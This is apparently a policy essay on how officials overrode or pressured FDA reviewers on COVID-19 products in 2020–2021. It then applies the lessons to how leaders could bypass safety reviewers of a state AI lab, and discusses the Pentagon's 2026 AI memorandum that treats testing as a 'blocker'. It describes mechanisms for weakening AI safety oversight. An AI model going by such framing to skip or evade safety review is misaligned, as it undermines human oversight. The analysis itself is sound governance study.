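Scientists protested, and on Monday Hahn apologised on Twitter without going through the administration's usual clearance. An adviser at the health department insisted that Hahn had nothing to correct, since 35% was right as a relative figure. The department then had the FDA cancel the contract of the consultant who had recommended the apology, possibly in retaliation, according to the Select Subcommittee. Trump and Azar had exaggerated the benefit at the same press conference, and neither corrected himself. The embarrassment was a turning point for the FDA. *How the F.D.A.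 Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020) reports that Hahn told his senior scientists he would now handle calls from the White House himself, to put a "cocoon" around the agency.

Large trials did not support the August claims. The biggest trial discussed in *Association between convalescent plasma treatment and mortality in COVID-19*, Britain's RECOVERY, had more than 11,000 participants and found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

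Some researchers still defend the authorization. Casadevall, Dragotakes and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent Plasma Use in the United States was inversely correlated with COVID-19*, report that about 500,000 Americans received plasma in the first year of the pandemic. They found lower death rates when hospitals used more plasma and asked whether hesitancy about it had led to deaths. But this was a correlation, and hospitals were changing other parts of their care during the same months. Paneth, Casadevall and Joyner (2023), in *The emergency use authorization for COVID‐19 convalescent plasma reduced mortality*, also reject the idea that an EUA discourages trials. They count 18 randomised plasma trials between the EUA and September 2021, compared with two before it. Joyner and several of the 2021 paper's other contributors work at the Mayo Clinic, which ran the access programme.

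### The two-month rule for vaccines

In the summer of 2020, the FDA decided that a company seeking an emergency use authorization (EUA) for a vaccine should first follow its trial participants for a median of at least two months after their final dose. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn said the agency chose that period based on when side effects usually appear. The FDA told the companies informally while they were setting up their trials, and in early September a small team in its vaccines office wrote the rule into formal guidance.

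Trump had been promising a vaccine before the election on 3 November. To meet the rule by then, a company would have needed to give half of its participants their second dose by 4 September, and the FDA would still have needed time to check the data. The guidance therefore effectively ruled out an authorization before the election.

FDA staff hoped to publish the guidance on 23 September. Two unnamed officials told Kaplan and colleagues that Meadows called Hahn out of a task force meeting that day and told him to drop it, saying it was unnecessary and would delay a vaccine. That evening Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Another official said Meadows was only worried that changing the rules mid-trial would confuse companies. This explanation is not very convincing, because the companies had known about the rule for months and some of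 them wanted the FDA to publish it.

Azar and two of his aides, none of them doctors, questioned the 60 days in meetings and calls, as did White House staff. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that he objected to any changes, partly because news of them would leak and make people trust the vaccines even less. Marks sent him a World Health Organization proposal that would have required more safety data than the FDA's. On 29 September Marks wrote that the uncertainty was doing more harm than a decision either way would, and suggested that they decide by the end of the day whether to give up on the guidance.

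Agency staff instead published a shortened version of the guidance in briefing papers for the FDA's vaccine advisory committee, which was due to meet on 22 October. They put it in an appendix, reordered the paragraphs and called it a summary of advice already given to companies. The agency normally posts briefing papers online a few days before a meeting, but staff posted these on 6 October, more than two weeks before the meeting. Hahn told the White House beforehand but did not ask for permission. According to Kaplan and colleagues, the White House had about an hour's notice.

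Later that day Meadows phoned Hahn to say the White House had cleared the formal guidance. On Twitter, Trump called the guidance "another political hit job". The White House had held up the document for about two weeks without changing the two-month requirement, which the companies were already following.

### The authorization of Pfizer's vaccine

Pfizer applied for an EUA on 20 November. The FDA's outside advisers endorsed the vaccine on Thursday 10 December, and that evening Meadows texted Hahn to ask for a call. Hahn told Meadows later in the evening that the agency had decided to go ahead with the EUA, according to the Select Subcommittee.

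On Friday morning Trump called the FDA "a big, old, slow turtle" and told Hahn to get the vaccines out. Meadows texted Hahn three times asking him to call. Accounts of their conversation differ. In Lemire, Superville and Perrone's *Reports: White House threatens Hahn's job over vaccine approval* (2020), an unnamed official said Meadows had warned Hahn that his job was in jeopardy unless the FDA issued the authorization before Saturday. Axios' *Meadows hints FDA chief's job is in jeopardy over coronavirus vaccine* (2020) described a hint, not an explicit threat.

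Hahn immediately called the reports untrue. Two days later he denied that the administration had pressured the agency to hurry, according to KFF Health News' *'Useless And Unfortunate': Final-Hour White House Pressure On FDA Reported* (2020). But he later told the Select Subcommittee that Meadows had been "very demonstrative" and had begun a remark that could have been about his position. When Hahn asked what he meant, Meadows hung up. The remark was closer to a hint than a threat, and Hahn's account of it suggests that his public denials were misleading.

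The FDA issued the EUA on Friday. Officials had expected it within days even before the call, and Hahn had reported the decision the night before, so the pressure may have affected only when on Friday the FDA acted. The authorization was not premature, because the vaccine had met the standard that the reviewers set in the summer, and outside experts had questioned the evidence in public. But the call could still damage confidence in the decision. Moncef Slaoui, a leader of the government's vaccine programme, said that if the call had happened, it would not have helped to persuade Americans to get vaccinated.

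### The cost of delay

The White House had a serious argument for speed. Its communications director, Alyssa Farah, said it encouraged the FDA to follow the science but also to work around the clock on products that would save American lives. Hahn recalled that Trump wanted the vaccines quickly "to save lives". By early December more than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, and Britain had authorized the same vaccine on 2 December, as the BMJ reported in *White House demands to know how UK approved vaccine before FDA* (2020).

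Nine days separated the British and American authorizations. At 2,000 deaths a day, about 18,000 Americans died in between, but a faster FDA review would have prevented far fewer deaths than that. Vaccines take time to work, so a dose on 2 December would have come too late for most of those people. Doses were also scarce. The United States expected 40 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine in December, enough for 20 million people, or about 6% of the population. Everyone else had to wait for manufacturers to make more, however quickly the FDA acted. The BMJ concluded that the race to approve the vaccine might have more symbolic importance than importance for patients.

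But an earlier authorization would have helped anyone whose dose was ready. The first doses were for health workers and nursing home residents, who faced some of the greatest danger. During an outbreak in a nursing home, a nine-day delay could be fatal for residents.

The two-month rule probably had a drawback too. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied 11 days later. If it could otherwise have applied straight away, the rule delayed the vaccine by up to 11 days.

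The FDA also chose some of its delay. Its rules require an advisory committee meeting before full approval but not before an emergency use authorization, yet it held one on 10 December. Hahn said that the agency was unusual in analysing the raw trial data itself and would not simply accept a company's summary. He also worried that a hasty decision would put people off the vaccine. Some of the time spent on review could therefore save lives if it persuaded enough doubters to get vaccinated. Nobody measured that effect, and a critic could fairly answer that Britain reviewed the data faster and authorized the same vaccine.

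### Elections, the pandemic and rivalry

Trump's officials had two main reasons to hurry, the pandemic and the election, and both often favored the same action. In the release inequality, the deaths that an effective product would prevent during a delay are part of c, the ordinary cost of waiting. The election doesn't belong in the inequality because re-election benefits the president, not the patients. Trump asked for plasma before his party's convention and told supporters that a vaccine might come before "a special date". Hatfill suggested to Navarro that infections would start to fall around the time people voted if patients got hydroxychloroquine soon enough.

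The election can't explain all of the pressure, because Meadows was still pushing on 11 December, after it was over. Trump may have wanted the credit before he left office, or he may have meant it when he told Hahn to "start saving lives".

Rivalry between states played little part. White House staff held a regular "China Virus Huddle", but the name blamed China for the disease and had nothing to do with a race to cure it. The closest example of a race effect involved an ally, Britain. On 2 December Hahn told Meadows that Britain was about to authorize Pfizer's vaccine, and Meadows told Hahn and Marks to come to his office that day. The White House had already called Hahn in on 1 December to discuss the pace of the review, so Britain's decision may have added to the pressure but did not start it.

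Being second to Britain hurt American pride somewhat but did not harm national security. A leader who believed that China was about to gain a military advantage would have a much stronger reason to summon the reviewers. These episodes show how political leaders press reviewers when people are dying and an election is near, but they don't show how the FDA would have handled pressure driven by fear of a military rival.

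### Which standards gave way

This tally stops at the end of 2020, before the separate dispute over full licensure in 2021.

| Decision | Standard at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine, March | Reasonable belief that the drug may be effective | Gave way in substance: the FDA accepted minimal data, though it limited use to hospital patients |
| Hydroxychloroquine, June to August | The same standard, with better evidence | Held: the FDA revoked the EUA and refused to restore it |
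| Plasma, authorization | More evidence of a benefit, as the NIH wanted | Partly gave way: the FDA did one more analysis but authorized plasma before any randomised trial had shown a significant benefit |
| Plasma, public claims | An accurate account of the evidence | Gave way until Hahn's apology the next day |
| Vaccines, September and October | Median of two months' follow-up | Held, after a delay in publishing it |
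| Pfizer's vaccine, December | The same two months, plus a public meeting of outside advisers | Held: the pressure affected the timing at most |

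## How senior officials took over a vaccine review in 2021

In the summer of 2021, under President Joe Biden, the FDA was deciding whether to license Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Americans had been getting it under an emergency use authorization (EUA) since December, so a licence would mainly affect who was willing to take it or could be required to. Senior officials wanted the licence sooner than the agency's vaccines office would promise it, and in July they took over the review from the office.

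Krause and his director, Marion Gruber, lost control of the review, so his 2024 testimony gives the losing side's account. The emails he cites, collected in Tierney, Marks and Gruber's *Catching up* (2021), support most of his timeline.

### The shrinking timetable

Krause says Pfizer completed its application on 16 May, while *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Naik, 2021) gives 18 May. The FDA put the application on its fastest standard schedule, which allowed about eight months, but the office already knew the vaccine well and planned to finish much earlier.

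| Target for a decision | Who set it | Time after the application was complete |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2022 | The FDA's schedule for priority reviews | 8 months |
| Mid-October 2021 | Gruber and Krause, agreed with Peter Marks in June | 5 months |
| 15 September 2021 | Gruber and Krause, at Marks's request in early July | Just under 4 months |
| "As rapidly as possible" | Marks, after he took over on 19 July | Licensed on 23 August, after just over 3 months |

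Marks was still head of the biologics centre, and therefore Gruber's superior. Krause testified that Marks at first thought 15 September was reasonable. FDA minutes (2021) show that the review team learned of the new date on 9 July. Within a week Marks was pressing for an earlier one.

Gruber answered on 15 July with a four-page memo. In her covering email, she warned that the office could not go faster without "cutting corners and lowering our review standards", which she would not be able to defend. The trial had more than 40,000 participants, and Pfizer had added months of safety and efficacy data since the EUA. The office was analysing the raw data itself, as it had for the EUA, and examining reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in vaccinated people.

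Marks had offered more staff, but Gruber thought they would slow the review down. The bottleneck was the clinical review, where later parts depended on earlier ones, and newcomers would have to learn the file before they could help. Moving experienced doctors onto the clinical review would also delay other work, and the office had already put off reviewing some Pfizer studies in pregnant women and people with weak immune systems.

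Marks told Janet Woodcock, the acting FDA commissioner, that Gruber and Krause were "intransigent". The next morning he put his complaints on record, writing to a manager at the centre that Gruber had only two clinical reviewers working on the application and had repeatedly turned down help. He also told Woodcock that the reviewers were treating the application as a conventional review or a learning exercise, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Marks Was Frustrated About Slow Completion Of 2021 Comirnaty Review*.

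At 11:10 that morning, 16 July, Woodcock wrote to Marks about what he could find out "when you take over". At 5:39 that afternoon, Gruber sent the week-by-week schedule that Marks had been asking for. Woodcock and Marks were therefore planning the takeover before they saw how Gruber meant to use the time. After reading the schedule, Marks thought he could cut three weeks from it. On Monday 19 July, he and Woodcock relieved Gruber and Krause of managing the review.

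### How the takeover worked

Woodcock and Marks used their lawful authority over the office to change who managed the review and who decided when it was finished. Most of the people doing the work stayed the same, and nobody ordered the reviewers to change a finding. This was still an override, because it replaced the office's judgment about how much time the review needed, but it produced no document in which a superior rejected the reviewers' conclusions. The FDA's official summary says only that the review committee recommended approval.

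That evening Gruber sent Marks her managers' questions, including whether he would attend all of the team's meetings and deal directly with its chair. She reported "a great deal of Angst and uncertainty" and asked whether she would ever get the file back. Krause said that he and Gruber kept contributing to the review under Marks.

Marks wanted nearly everyone available to spend four weeks on the application, but he never gave the staff a new target date. At least some steps happened earlier than Gruber had planned. Her schedule put the first comments on the package insert, the official leaflet for doctors, in mid-August. Naik sent them to Pfizer on 28 July, before the team had reviewed the sections on side effects and clinical trials (*Preliminary comments on Package Insert*, 2021). In its approval letter, the FDA accepted a draft of the insert that Pfizer had submitted on 21 August, two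 days before the FDA licensed the vaccine. It is less clear how the clinical review, the bottleneck in Gruber's schedule, finished early.

The faster schedule left no time for an advisory committee meeting. Krause thought a meeting would certainly have been possible under the mid-October target, but perhaps not under the September one. The FDA also waited until 8 November, 11 weeks after the approval, to publish the summary of its review. The agency had held a public meeting of outside experts before granting the EUA, so the full licence received less public scrutiny.

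But the licence was probably not premature. Krause told Congress that the FDA had evaluated the vaccine thoroughly in the end, and that the departures from normal process had not affected its safety or efficacy. His testimony is strong evidence because he had good reason to be critical.

The review's early finish does not necessarily contradict Gruber's warning about lower standards. Krause explained that the leadership had asked for a date by which the office was certain it could finish. Such a date has to allow for slow replies from Pfizer and surprises in the data. If neither happens, the review can end sooner without anyone skipping a step. On 15 July, neither Gruber nor Marks could have known that the review would go so smoothly.

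Krause also described cases in which an FDA centre director openly overruled reviewers on technical grounds. Marks did so more than once for Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, most recently in the week before Krause testified. Some years earlier, the head of the drugs centre had approved eteplirsen, another muscular dystrophy drug from the same company, against the advice of both the review team and an advisory committee. The FDA's acting chief scientist concluded that the evidence did not justify approval, but the commissioner backed the centre director without considering the scientific merits. These cases show that officials sometimes overrule reviewers even when there is no pandemic or foreign rival.

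### The case for speed

Gruber wrote down the reasons Woodcock and Marks gave her at the 19 July meeting. COVID-19 cases were rising in the United States and abroad, largely because of the new Delta variant. They thought that people who were wary of a vaccine with only an EUA would be more willing to take a licensed one. They also said that states could not require vaccination until the FDA had licensed a vaccine.

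The argument about wary people is reasonable, because an earlier licence could prevent infections. About 80 million eligible Americans were still unvaccinated that September. If a licence persuaded 1% of them to get vaccinated, issuing it three weeks earlier would protect 800,000 people three weeks sooner, in the middle of a wave. But the emails contain no estimate of how many people were waiting for full approval, so it is hard to say whether the gain justified removing the office's leaders.

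Krause doubted that public confidence was the main concern. If it had been, he argued, the FDA would have called an advisory committee meeting and published its summary promptly. Urgency doesn't explain the delay in publishing the summary, which could have come out soon after the approval without delaying any doses. A defender could argue that urgency does explain skipping the meeting, which would have taken weeks while people were dying.

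The argument that the FDA should hurry because of mandates is harder to defend, since other authorities decide whether anyone must take a vaccine. Gruber told congressional investigators that mandates had never come up in a vaccine licensing decision before. A mandate could save lives, but it also makes an FDA mistake more serious, because people worried about the evidence can no longer simply decline.

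### What Krause could not show

The Defense Department and New York State announced mandates on 23 August, the day the FDA licensed the vaccine. Krause inferred that the pressure for speed had come from outside the FDA. He reasoned that mandates were not the agency's responsibility, so its leaders were unlikely to have cited them unless someone else wanted them. He also thought that something must have happened in early July to change Marks's mind about the September date. He added that acting commissioners who hope for the permanent job are especially exposed to political pressure.

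He had no direct evidence of an order. When a congressman asked him about it in the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Follow the Science?* (2024), he said he couldn't speculate about what politicians had been thinking. But he saw "significant circumstantial evidence" that the wish for mandates was connected to the faster review.

The emails of Tierney and colleagues don't settle the matter. They cover only 8 to 19 July, and none mentions the White House or mandates, but the officials also arranged several phone calls whose content is unknown. Woodcock's office began setting up a meeting with Marks about the review on 12 July, three days before Gruber's memo, so Gruber's refusal to move the date can't have first drawn the commissioner's attention.

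In the emails, Marks gave the worsening pandemic as his reason. He also told Woodcock, "I have Warp Speed to live up to!", referring to Operation Warp Speed, the government programme that had sped up vaccine development in 2020. He had been involved in its early stages. The remark suggests another explanation, that Marks believed in the cause and needed no instructions from the White House.

Marks later confirmed part of Krause's account. In February 2024 he testified that there had been "an acknowledgment that an approval could allow vaccine mandates to occur", according to a letter from the Republican-led Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024). Senior FDA officials therefore had mandates in mind, but it remains unproven that anyone outside the agency told them to hurry.

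### Republican and Democratic accounts

Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published their conclusions on 24 June 2024 in *Politics, Private Interests, and the Biden Administration's Deviation from Agency Regulations*. Two days later Thomas Massie, who chaired the subcommittee that held the hearing, said that Marks had wanted to cut three weeks in line with Biden's expected mandates, and that he had "fired" Gruber and Krause because they wanted more time to study side effects. Jim Jordan, the full committee's chairman, added that people may have been harmed as a result.

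Massie was right about the three weeks and the change of leadership, but Marks did not fire anyone. Gruber and Krause kept their jobs until they resigned in late August, after the vaccine was licensed. Jordan gave no example of anyone the faster schedule had harmed, and Krause testified that safety had not suffered.

Jerrold Nadler, the committee's senior Democrat, called the investigation a conspiracy theory. He said every witness had described a complete and rigorous review, and he quoted Marks's statement that the FDA had cut no corners on safety, effectiveness or quality. He also quoted Gruber and Krause in his opening statement, but those remarks were about the EUA in December 2020, so they don't address a complaint about the licence. Democrats cited an estimate that vaccines had prevented 3.2 million American deaths by November 2022. That is a good argument for the vaccines, but most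 of the benefit did not depend on whether the licence came in August or September.

Both parties were also selective about Gruber's reasons. Marks testified that she and Krause "were concerned about the workload", which the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic found highly questionable because the two had also raised the myocarditis risk. In her memo, Gruber wrote at length about staff shortages and the backlog, and complained about refurbished laptops, but she also insisted on a careful look at myocarditis and other possible side effects.

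### Myocarditis and later safety data

The FDA knew about the myocarditis risk when Marks took over. Surveillance had detected it after millions of people received the vaccine under the EUA. On 13 July the agency told Pfizer to add myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the lining around the heart) to its safety monitoring plan by 19 July, according to the FDA's *BioNTech Manufacturing GmbH's COMIRNATY BLA Documentation Review Memo* (2021).

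Krause told the 2024 hearing that early studies had found myocarditis in about one in 5,000 vaccinated young men, most often after the second dose. Most cases were mild, but not all, and a diagnosis could keep a young man out of sport. Myocarditis was much less common after third and later doses. Andrew Pavia, an infectious disease specialist whom the Democrats cited repeatedly, said that many careful investigations had found that serious side effects were uncommon and that the benefits greatly outweighed them.

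More time with the trial data would probably not have revealed much more about the risk of myocarditis in young men. The FDA assessed safety in about 22,000 vaccinated people and a similar number who received a placebo, according to its approval announcement. If a tenth of the vaccinated group were young men, that would be 2,200 people. At a rate of one myocarditis case in 5,000, the expected number of cases among them is 0.44, so the trial could easily have had none.

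The reviewers needed time to decide what Pfizer should study next. By law the company had to plan further research in children, and Gruber told investigators that the myocarditis risk had made this plan more complicated. Marks was asking her to finish that work faster too. So the takeover could have weakened the follow-up studies even if it did not change the approval decision, though Krause did not claim that it weakened them.

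### Deadlines and drug safety

One vaccine's review can't show whether hurried reviews are generally more dangerous. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) covered many drugs, comparing those approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline with those approved at other times. These deadlines are target dates the FDA has had for its decisions since the 1990s, and approvals tend to bunch up just before them.

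In the figures first published, the odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high if the FDA had approved it just before a deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so this estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter and colleagues published a correction, so the original figures are not a reliable measure of the effect's size.

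The comparison also can't prove that the deadlines caused the problems. Drugs with worrying data may take longer to review, which would make them more likely to reach the deadline, and they would also be more likely to cause trouble later. The study doesn't fit the 2021 case well either, because the FDA licensed Pfizer's vaccine almost five months before its official deadline, which would have put it in the comparison group. The pressure came from a superior who kept asking for an earlier date, and a study of official deadlines wouldn't capture that.

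### The president's date for boosters

Biden set a much more public deadline on 18 August, when he announced that boosters would be available by 20 September. Krause described this as a plan for everyone over 16. The plan depended on review by the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but no company had yet applied, and Woodcock was among the officials who endorsed it. Gruber resigned on 27 August and Krause three days later, though both stayed on for a time. On 13 September they and 16 other experts published an article in the *Lancet* that drew on 93 studies and argued that the general population did not yet need boosters. Marks then removed Gruber from managing the advisory committee's 17 September meeting. The committee nevertheless voted 16–2 that the evidence did not support a Pfizer booster for everyone aged 16 and over, then unanimously backed one for people aged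 65 and over. On 22 September the FDA authorized boosters for that group and younger adults at high risk because of their health or work. It extended them to all adults in November, shortly before the Omicron variant caused a new wave of deaths. The president's date passed without the general booster he had promised. The public vote made it harder for the FDA's leaders to approve one straight away, but the restriction lasted only about two months.

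## Who could overrule a safety reviewer in a state AI lab

In 2021 the FDA's leaders got an earlier vaccine decision by taking the review away from the people who managed it. A president or cabinet secretary in charge of a state AI lab could likewise take a safety review away from its reviewers, and would have at least five other ways to bypass them.

| Lever | What a leader could do | What a statute could do about it |
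|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Tell the reviewer to approve the model, or tell the lab to deploy it anyway | Give the sign-off to a named official, so that nobody else's approval counts |
| Dismissal | Fire the reviewer, or fire a superior who protects the reviewer | Probably little for the head of a review body; the law on lower-ranking reviewers is unsettled |
| Reassignment | Give the review to someone more willing | Specify who must do the review and how |
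| Budget | Leave the office with too few people to finish in time | Fund the office separately and set a minimum size |
| Deadline | Name a date that leaves no time for a full review | Set a minimum period for review |
| Waiver | Set aside the department's own testing rules | Turn those rules into law, which the department can't waive |

Some of these limits would be weaker than they look because they depend on who can fire whom. If Congress gave the sign-off to a named safety official, the secretary couldn't lawfully sign instead. But if the president could fire that official, a refusal would last only until the president found a replacement willing to sign.

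### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years Congress could protect members of some federal commissions from dismissal. The law let the president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 Trump fired an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these grounds. The administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

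On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone else who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI safety board would lack.

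It is less certain that a state lab's reviewers would be using executive power. The Court did not fully define the term. Its examples were writing rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them, and a board that tested only the government's own models would do none of these. But deciding whether the military may use a system seems at least as close to the president's own job as making a decision about a private business. A board that could block a deployment would therefore probably get no protection. A purely advisory board might have a better case, but leaders could ignore its advice.

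Most reviewers would rank lower, as ordinary civil servants or "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a more senior official. The Court did not decide whether the president can fire inferior officers directly, or whether Congress can still protect them. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may also raise doubts about civil servants' job protections. Even if all these protections survive, a president could tell the secretary to move a stubborn reviewer to other work, and could replace a secretary who refused.

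Congress can still control how an agency decides. It can require a quorum, a supermajority vote or Senate confirmation of board members. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general procedural rules for agencies. These requirements can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. A president who believes the country is in a race would have an obvious reason to veto a bill that imposed them.

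### The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the military's senior leaders a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Under the strategy, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth uses race framing throughout the memorandum, and he also uses several of the levers described above.

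He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". This settles the release inequality before anyone tests a model. He would rank the two risks the same way even if a reviewer found that a new model was ten times as dangerous as the last one.

Hegseth's use of "alignment" is not entirely clear. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. If he means that, he is treating delay as worse than one of the main faults that AI safety reviewers look for. But officials also use the word for agreement between offices, which fits the sentence too. In that case, he is telling officials not to wait for every office to agree, and the safety reviewers could be one of those offices.

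Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the Pentagon's AI work, to arrange deliveries so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this target is also to be a primary criterion when the Pentagon buys models, so a vendor that wanted a longer trial would be at a disadvantage. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the 30-day target was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building frameworks for testing.

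Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, alongside problems with contracting and hiring. Another blocker is the authorization to operate, the security approval software needs before it can run on a military network. He says officials should weigh risks "as if we were at war", which is emergency framing without a legal declaration. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech that month in which Hegseth said the department was "blowing up" such barriers and now treated them as "operational risks".

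A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for the board. He told a House subcommittee that he also oversees the AI office and the Test Resource Management Center, which supports weapons testing (Michael, 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*). He is therefore responsible both for how quickly AI reaches the troops and for which rules to waive to speed it up. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers. Tillipman pointed out that it also does not mention compensating controls, which are safeguards that make up for a waived requirement.

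Hegseth's measures of success also reward speed. The AI office must track and rank projects by speed and impact and report on them each month. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. A project that skipped a safety test would not score lower on any of these measures, at least until something went wrong.

The officials have a good reason to hurry. Cameron Stanley, the head of the AI office, said that an authorization to operate can take as long as two years, so software and AI models can be out of date before anyone uses them, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Hegseth also writes that models keep becoming more robust. If he is right, a long review can leave soldiers using an older, less reliable model than the one under review.

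He wants operators to try systems early and give feedback within days. That is a sensible way to improve a program that drafts reports, because the user can see a bad draft and delete it. It is much harder to defend for Agent Network, another of the memorandum's projects. Agent Network covers everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike, so some mistakes would kill people before any feedback arrived.

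### What the Pentagon has done since

No specific waiver by the board appears to be public. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, credit it with starting the long-overdue removal of barriers, but they don't name one. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that his office had cut the time it takes to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days, but he doesn't mention any waivers either. Outsiders can't tell whether the board has waived safety tests or only paperwork.

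The Pentagon has often been slower than Hegseth wanted. In his January speech he promised that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would join the department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, later that month. It arrived on 31 August, along with OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By then both had cleared the security level for sensitive but unclassified data. The reason for the seven-month delay is unclear, so it can't be credited to cautious reviewers, but the secretary's order to move fast was evidently not enough to prevent it.

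Kane and Chaudhry report that the department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Their main worry is that the department can't evaluate what it deploys. On 1 May it increased the number of companies authorized to supply frontier AI to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff or facilities for evaluation. If each company released a new model every three months, reviewers would have 32 models a year to assess instead of four. If each review took 30 days, they would usually be reviewing two or three models at once. With no more staff than before, they would have to do less work on each model, even if nobody waived a rule.

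Trump gave testing more weight in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for rigorous testing. But it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make frontier models available "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry write that it mandates deployment within a month. The public text contains no such deadline, though it provides for a classified annex.

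The same memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Hegseth had set his 30-day target about nine months before those methods were due. Hegseth's own memorandum had listed testing as a blocker, which would weaken any argument that the department had other tests in the meantime.

The board can't waive duties that Congress has put into law. The defence authorization act for 2026 contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). One requires a committee of senior Pentagon officials to make policy on evaluating AI, among other things. The act also contains binding requirements for AI cybersecurity frameworks and for assessment teams drawn from several offices (Courtney, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). But a duty to assess a model doesn't oblige anyone to reject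 a bad one, and Pentagon officials will set the pass mark unless Congress does.

### Buying AI and building it

Hegseth's memorandum is about adopting AI that companies have already built. It doesn't set rules for a frontier lab. Stanley told Congress that the department should use commercial innovation, not compete with it. The memorandum is evidence of how defence leaders think about delay, but a state lab would work under different conditions.

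The 30-day period starts when a company releases a model to the public. By then the company has normally done its own tests, and over the next month outside users will find more of the model's faults. A state lab's model might have no users outside the government, in which case reviewers given 30 days by a secretary would have to find those faults themselves.

A company can also refuse the government's terms. Hegseth's memorandum requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on terms barring the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordering staff to purge its products. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reports. A reviewer employed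 by a state lab would have no product to withhold or contract to negotiate.

The Pentagon may begin to develop AI as well as buy it. Stanley described plans for national computing centres of at least 100 megawatts each, where the department could train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. Trump's June memorandum also allows agencies to develop AI themselves when commercial products are unsuitable. If the Pentagon trained a frontier model at one of these centres, the January memorandum, as worded, would let the board waive the department's rules for testing it.

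### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon already has an internal reviewer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff by about half. In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

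Officials said the cuts would save money, and critics warned that they could lead to costly mistakes. Both could be right. An independent office may repeat some of the armed services' own tests, and removing duplicates saves money every year. But a serious fault that reaches production can cost far more than the test that would have found it, and nobody can count the faults that a smaller office misses.

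This case shows how budget cuts can weaken a reviewer that exists by law. Hegseth didn't need to abolish the office or reject any of its findings. A secretary could weaken a state lab's safety office in the same way if Congress protected the office but not its staff and funding. The officials' reason was cost, so the case is not evidence that race framing leads to overrides.

### The reactor pilot programme

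The Energy Department's programme for experimental nuclear reactors is a closer parallel. The department both promotes the reactors and decides whether they are safe enough to run. It also runs the Genesis Mission, the nearest thing the United States has to a state AI lab.

In a May 2025 executive order, Trump told the energy secretary to "approve at least three reactors", with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The deadline was the country's 250th birthday and had no technical significance. The department did not announce its selected projects until August 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive*. So Trump had ordered three approvals before the reviewers knew which designs they would review.

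The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally oversees commercial reactors, through a public process. But the Energy Department has long regulated its own research and weapons reactors, and the pilot programme extended that authority to privately built ones, including some outside its laboratories. Many of the department's safety requirements are in internal "orders", which it can change without asking for public comment.

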